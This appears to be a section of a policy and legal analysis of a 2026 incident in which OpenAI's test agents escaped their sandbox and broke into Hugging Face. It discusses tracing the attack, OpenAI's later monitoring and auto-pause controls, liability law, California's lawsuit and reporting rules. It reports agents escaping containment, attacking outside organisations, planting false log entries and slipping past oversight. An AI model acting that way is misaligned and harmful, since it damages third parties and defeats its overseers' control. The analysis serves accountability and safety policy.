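Public disclosure of an attack reaches companies that nobody thought to ask about it. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* describes Clement Delangue's call for OpenAI to release details of the attack for others to study. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date. The technical report appeared 33 days later.

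Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's postmortem contained almost none of the agents' reasoning in their own words and none of the employees' reasoning. The complaint is fair for the technical report, but the shorter summary OpenAI published the same day quoted several of the agents' thoughts and messages. Other victims would probably find addresses, account names and times more useful than this reasoning. OpenAI has since kept a public page, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, with findings about other outside parties that its models affected.

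### What could have led to OpenAI sooner

Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13 and learned whose they were on July 20. Some records and identifiers might have shortened that delay much more than others.

| Remedy | Likely effect on the search |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of the evaluation by OpenAI | Could have made the search unnecessary by stopping the agents before the break-in |
| A search of OpenAI's transcripts after Hugging Face's announcement | Could have found the source three or four days sooner |
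| Exchange of evidence when OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face | Could have saved up to three days |
| Longer logs at the sandbox host | Might have shown connections arriving from OpenAI's network |
| A separate credential for each run | Would have identified the runs faster once OpenAI was looking, but not told Hugging Face where to look |
| Agent identifiers | Probably little, because the attack came through other people's computers |
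| Customer checks | None, because the customers were victims too |

The two easiest measures are for a model developer to search its agents' transcripts and to talk with the company that was attacked. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17, OpenAI already had transcripts in which hundreds of agents discussed the attack, and searching for Hugging Face's name would have found some of them. Neither company had much reason to suspect at the time that these transcripts existed. But a developer could routinely run such a search whenever a company announces an attack by unidentified agents.

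Hugging Face could also have given OpenAI a list of suspicious accounts and network names during that contact. If the list had included the name of OpenAI's package server, someone at OpenAI would probably have recognized it. But Hugging Face may not have found the name by then, and investigators are understandably wary of telling every worried customer what they know.

### What OpenAI promised and what followed

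OpenAI's plan of action of August 26 covers research security, monitoring, the training of its models and incident response. Several of its promises should make agents easier to trace:

- OpenAI will keep a consistent baseline of monitoring for identities, network traffic and administrative activity across its research systems, with extra sensors on individual machines.
- It will improve how it collects security logs.
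- It will monitor the reasoning of agents in every training run and evaluation that uses tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.
- It will make clear who decides when to stop a run and when to notify affected outsiders.

The plan sets no minimum time for keeping logs and does not promise a separate credential for each run. It is mainly meant to contain and stop agents, with better records as a by-product.

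OpenAI's deadlines for its staff are also long compared with how quickly the agents acted. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On July 11, the agents posted Hugging Face's credentials on the message board 26 minutes after extracting them.

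OpenAI has since automated part of this response. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November 18 the company was monitoring all internal use of models with tools. If a research model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job that runs a model and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Such a register could also save investigators time, because they could check it instead of using scattered logs to work out what was running.

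The best evidence that the new arrangements work is how OpenAI handled another escape in September. Its monitors detected a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. In June, staff had seen agents moving through the research network and let the evaluation continue. The September incident suggests that detection and response have improved a good deal, although isolation failed again. Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI itself.

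On September 28, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to document the safety of an advanced reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, before continuing it. The documentation would cover how the developer investigates incidents. OpenAI presented these as early guidelines that it expected to change.

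### The objection from privacy

Keeping better records to trace attackers means keeping them on everybody else too. A provider's transcripts may contain a customer's unpublished code or medical questions, and a thief or a government could obtain them. This is partly why customers choose Zero Data Retention.

Recording and requesting less information answers part of this objection. A host can record which sandbox connected to which address without saving what the sandbox sent, and an investigator can ask about two minutes of traffic instead of a customer's whole history. Agent identifiers don't have to contain names. The issuer could hold the name and disclose it only after an incident, much as a license plate identifies a car's owner to the police but not to other drivers.

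These measures don't remove the conflict between privacy and tracing. Connection records can reveal that a company has been contacting a bankruptcy lawyer. Transcripts are the most private records and also the best evidence of what an operator wanted. A sensible policy would be to delete most transcripts fairly soon, keep account and connection records longer, and preserve everything relevant when a victim reports an attack. Some evidence would still be lost before anyone noticed the attack.

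### The limit set by open-weight models

Providers cannot monitor an attacker who runs an open-weight model on private computers. No one can force the attacker to attach an identifier either, because the attacker controls the harness. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about half a year in hacking ability.

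GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. If the gap between the best models and downloadable ones stays the same, anyone should be able to download a model with similar hacking skill by about January or February 2027. Provider records would still cover attacks that use the best models, but the attacks of late 2026 show that many intruders don't need them.

The victim's logs and the sandbox host's connection records are just as useful when the attacker runs an open-weight model. Large models need powerful chips, and many people use open-weight models through inference providers, companies that run models for customers. Those companies could keep the same account records as OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require inference providers, as well as developers and users, to secure the systems they control.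 Attackers who have their own chips or hijack someone else's cloud account would still escape a provider's checks.

If governments restricted open-weight models, as some people would recommend, investigators' work would also become harder. Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that an American model attacked an American company and a Chinese open model helped with the defense.

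## Who is responsible when an agent attacks without being told to

Investigators may trace an attack to a company's agents and still find that nobody at the company wanted it. In *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, an opinion article on the technology site TechRadar, Werner describes the Hugging Face intrusion as such a case, with no operator typing commands and nobody deciding what to try next.

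Werner, of Trend Micro, thinks the AI's independence is "irrelevant to the question of who is responsible". People at OpenAI chose the models, the task and the safeguards, and some staff had known since June that agents were moving through the company's network.

OpenAI's failure to contain the agents looks more like a mistake than a decision, though Werner calls it a decision too. The difference matters in law because most computer crimes require intent. Quite possibly, police would find nobody at OpenAI to arrest, but a court would still make the company pay.

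### Attacks that somebody ordered

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. Prosecutors don't have to prove malice. Someone who orders an agent to break into a bank's computers has the necessary intent, and federal law punishes anyone who willfully causes a crime as if they had carried it out themselves.

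An attacker can also be held responsible without picking each victim. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and disabled many computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction even though the program had spread without further direction (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026, *AI Gone Rogue*). The people behind exploit_agent, who left their system to attack without supervision, are in a similar position.

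### Attacks that an agent chose as a means

Suppose a shopkeeper asks an agent to find out what a rival will charge next month. The agent finds the rival's leaked password, signs in and downloads the price list. The shopkeeper wanted the prices but may not have wanted the agent to break in to get them.

To convict the shopkeeper, a prosecutor would need evidence of intent, such as an instruction to use any password the agent could find. But American courts generally treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was very likely and deliberately avoided confirming it. A shopkeeper whose agent had done the same thing last week, and who then told it to stop describing its methods, would risk conviction.

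If the shopkeeper really had no idea, the rival could still sue for negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The rival would have to show that the harm was foreseeable and that reasonable care would have prevented it. The agent's maker might share the blame if it knew its agents often attacked without being told to and had not warned customers.

*OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice* (Rutherford, 2026) connects the Hugging Face case with AB 316, a California law that bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they took reasonable care or could not have foreseen what happened.

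### Attacks that began as a test

OpenAI's agents meant to get into Hugging Face's systems. The legal news site Above the Law argues that this kind of purpose is what counts under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But a court can't convict a model, so it would have to treat the model's purpose as OpenAI's. Courts often do this when employees commit crimes on a company's behalf. According to Cohen and colleagues, no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

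Cohen and colleagues suggest another route, a provision that covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and "recklessly causes damage". Running a skilled hacking model with its safeguards off and a link to the outside world could well be reckless. But recklessness is enough only for the damage. The access must still be intentional, and OpenAI had tried to keep its agents in. Morris wanted his program to enter other people's computers. In another case they cite, a carmaker deliberately sent a software update to a customer's car and accidentally damaged it. Neither case deals with someone who never meant to reach the victim's computer.

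British law may have a similar gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya explains in *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) that the basic offense under the Computer Misuse Act requires intent to gain unauthorized access. It asks whether releasing a dangerous system negligently or recklessly should also be a crime.

A negligence suit doesn't require proof of intent. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* lists the companies that agents broke into, their workers, their customers and even shareholders as possible plaintiffs. Hugging Face could cite the June warnings and the package server that gave agents a way out. OpenAI could reply that Hugging Face's security flaws contributed to the damage.

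Another obstacle is that American courts are reluctant to award damages for negligence that causes only financial loss. In 2019, California's highest court rejected claims from businesses that had lost income because of a huge gas leak nearby. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act gives victims a separate right to sue, but not over negligently designed software.

Governments can also sue for public nuisance, which is unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the use of a river. They don't have to prove that the defendant meant to hurt anyone, and they normally ask the court to end the danger rather than compensate each victim. Courts disagree about how broadly public nuisance applies. California courts made three companies pay to clean up lead paint in homes, but Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a nuisance judgment against an opioid maker in 2021. Public nuisance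 probably fits a continuing program of risky tests better than a single break-in.

### When a state is responsible

Under international law, a state is responsible for what its agencies do, even when they exceed their instructions. If an intelligence service's AI agent attacked a hospital that no official had chosen as a target, the state would have trouble avoiding responsibility by blaming the agent. A state is also responsible for what private groups do on its instructions or under its direction or control.

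A government's control over an attack is hard to prove. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but did not hold it responsible for the rebels' abuses because the United States had not controlled those particular operations. By the same reasoning, a government that gave hacking agents to a criminal gang would not automatically be responsible for every break-in, though supplying the agents might itself be unlawful. Anthropic's description of the 2025 attackers as "state-sponsored" therefore does not settle how far China would be legally responsible, even if the attribution is correct.

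States that merely tolerate attackers have a weaker duty. The same court held in 1949 that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. Governments disagree about whether this rule is binding for cyberattacks.

The rule could apply to accidents at American companies too. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took data from Australian government websites. OpenAI's being an American company does not by itself make the United States responsible. Australia would have a better argument if American officials had known that more such attacks were likely and had done nothing.

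Governments would probably have reacted very differently if a foreign state had carried out the Hugging Face intrusion on purpose. In KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, said he thought Americans would call such an intrusion "a dangerous act of cyber-espionage" and eventually respond with an indictment or sanctions.

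### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

State officials began pressing OpenAI for answers in August. A coalition of attorneys general wrote to the company, and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on August 24. A public interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI in California over the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued the company on November 16.

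The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two main claims:

- **Unfair competition.** OpenAI misled its users and the public by promising that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring.
- **Public nuisance.** OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

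To win on either claim, California doesn't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended an attack. It argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

The unfair competition claim looks easier to prove, because a court can compare OpenAI's promises with what it did. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI did not carry out the continuous monitoring described in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could reply that its statements were too general to mislead anyone, or that they concerned other systems. A drawback of such suits is that companies may respond by promising less.

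#### What the 80 incidents are

The number most often quoted from the case, 80, is easy to misread. The state says OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

The complaint describes losses of control, which are not necessarily break-ins at other organizations, since agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems. But one incident can have several victims. The July attack also affected a Modal customer and the owner of a storage account. The complaint's other examples include the software repository RubyGems, the German programming site DseWiki and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia.

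The Beijing Daily reports in *失控80多次只公开披露27起，OpenAI被加州总检察长告了！* (2026) that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents, or about a third. OpenAI has also privately notified dozens of organizations, so victims of the other incidents may know about them. In some cases its agents had reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. Bonta says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about, so outsiders can't check how it counted them.

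#### What the state wants and how OpenAI replied

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, remove the danger, and give up any profits from the conduct. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

The size of the penalties depends on what the court counts as a violation, and California judges have considerable freedom to choose. If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, they would owe $400,000 in total. If it counted a million misled users, they would owe $5 billion. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models could easily matter more than the penalties.

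OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Other labs have had related problems. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reviewed its tests and found that its models had got into the systems of three outside organizations, two of which hadn't noticed. Anthropic blamed a configuration mistake that had left the models connected to the internet. Meta said an outside testing company had made a similar mistake with a Meta model.

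If the problem is common, OpenAI may find it easier to argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models under test, or on prompts to restrain them. But courts can find that a whole industry has been careless. Following industry practice also doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards.

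The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has cooperated. Bonta served a subpoena on September 30 and says the company sent little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. Pusateri told the Associated Press that OpenAI had engaged "constructively" with the attorney general's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's formal answer isn't due before mid-December.

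### Whether reporting laws would have covered the attack

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The reports are not public. Most categories of incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The harm from the Hugging Face attack was far below these thresholds.

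One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, even if no one is injured. KQED reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but this is debatable because the exclusion is for evaluations designed to bring out such deception, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. The false entries that some agents planted in their records might count as deception, but the entries were small tests, so OpenAI would have had a good argument that they showed no increased risk of catastrophe.

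New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and sets a much shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Its final version largely follows California's definitions. *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026) concludes that the attack would not have had to be reported under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. A similar attack in 2027 might therefore not have to be reported under any of the three either.

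Requiring OpenAI to report the attack would have made little difference, because it announced its role the day after discovering it, but a duty to report the warning signs could have mattered more. A 72-hour deadline counted from the June 27 alert would have expired on June 30, eleven days before the break-in. A 15-day deadline would have expired on July 12, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face. State officials might not have acted on a report, but someone at OpenAI would have had to investigate the alert properly to write one.

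### Whether developers should be strictly liable

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. American courts already apply this rule to blasting with explosives, keeping wild animals and selling defective products. Tech Observer describes a separate lawsuit that makes a defective-product claim over ChatGPT. But most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had never sold, so explosives are a closer comparison than defective products.

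The economic case for strict liability concerns the risk that remains after a developer has taken every reasonable precaution. Suppose a test is worth $6,000 to the developer and has a one-in-1,000 chance of doing $10 million of damage to somebody else. The expected damage is $10,000, more than the test is worth. A developer liable only for negligence will still run the test because it expects to pay nothing, but a strictly liable developer will cancel it because it would have to pay for any damage.

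Strict liability can also discourage worthwhile tests. In the same example, if the test would also help the developer fix a dangerous model and so save the public $20,000 on average, it is worth running. A strictly liable developer will still cancel it, because the benefit goes to other people. If strict liability deterred developers from running tests like ExploitGym, which help them choose safeguards, it could make their products more dangerous.

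Strict liability would help victims who can't see how a developer made its decisions. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document their reasons for every decision about safeguards, because a written risk analysis can be an effective defense against a charge of recklessness. That defense would not work under strict liability. Victims would still have to prove whose agents carried out the attack, and a small developer without insurance might be unable to pay for the damage.

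Developers would also have a stronger reason to keep quiet. Only one of the three organizations in Anthropic's case had noticed the intrusion. Suppose each was owed $1 million. A developer that came forward would have to pay $3 million, while one that stayed silent would pay at most $1 million, and only if the victim that noticed could identify the developer. Negligence law creates a similar incentive, but a careful developer can admit to an accident without automatically having to pay.

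Strict liability makes most sense when a developer's own agents escape from its own tests, because the developer controls the model, the task and the confinement, while the victim controls none of them. It makes less sense when a customer orders an attack or a stranger modifies an open-weight model. Even a rule limited to escapes from tests would need to require developers to report them, with penalties high enough that developers wouldn't gain by hiding them.
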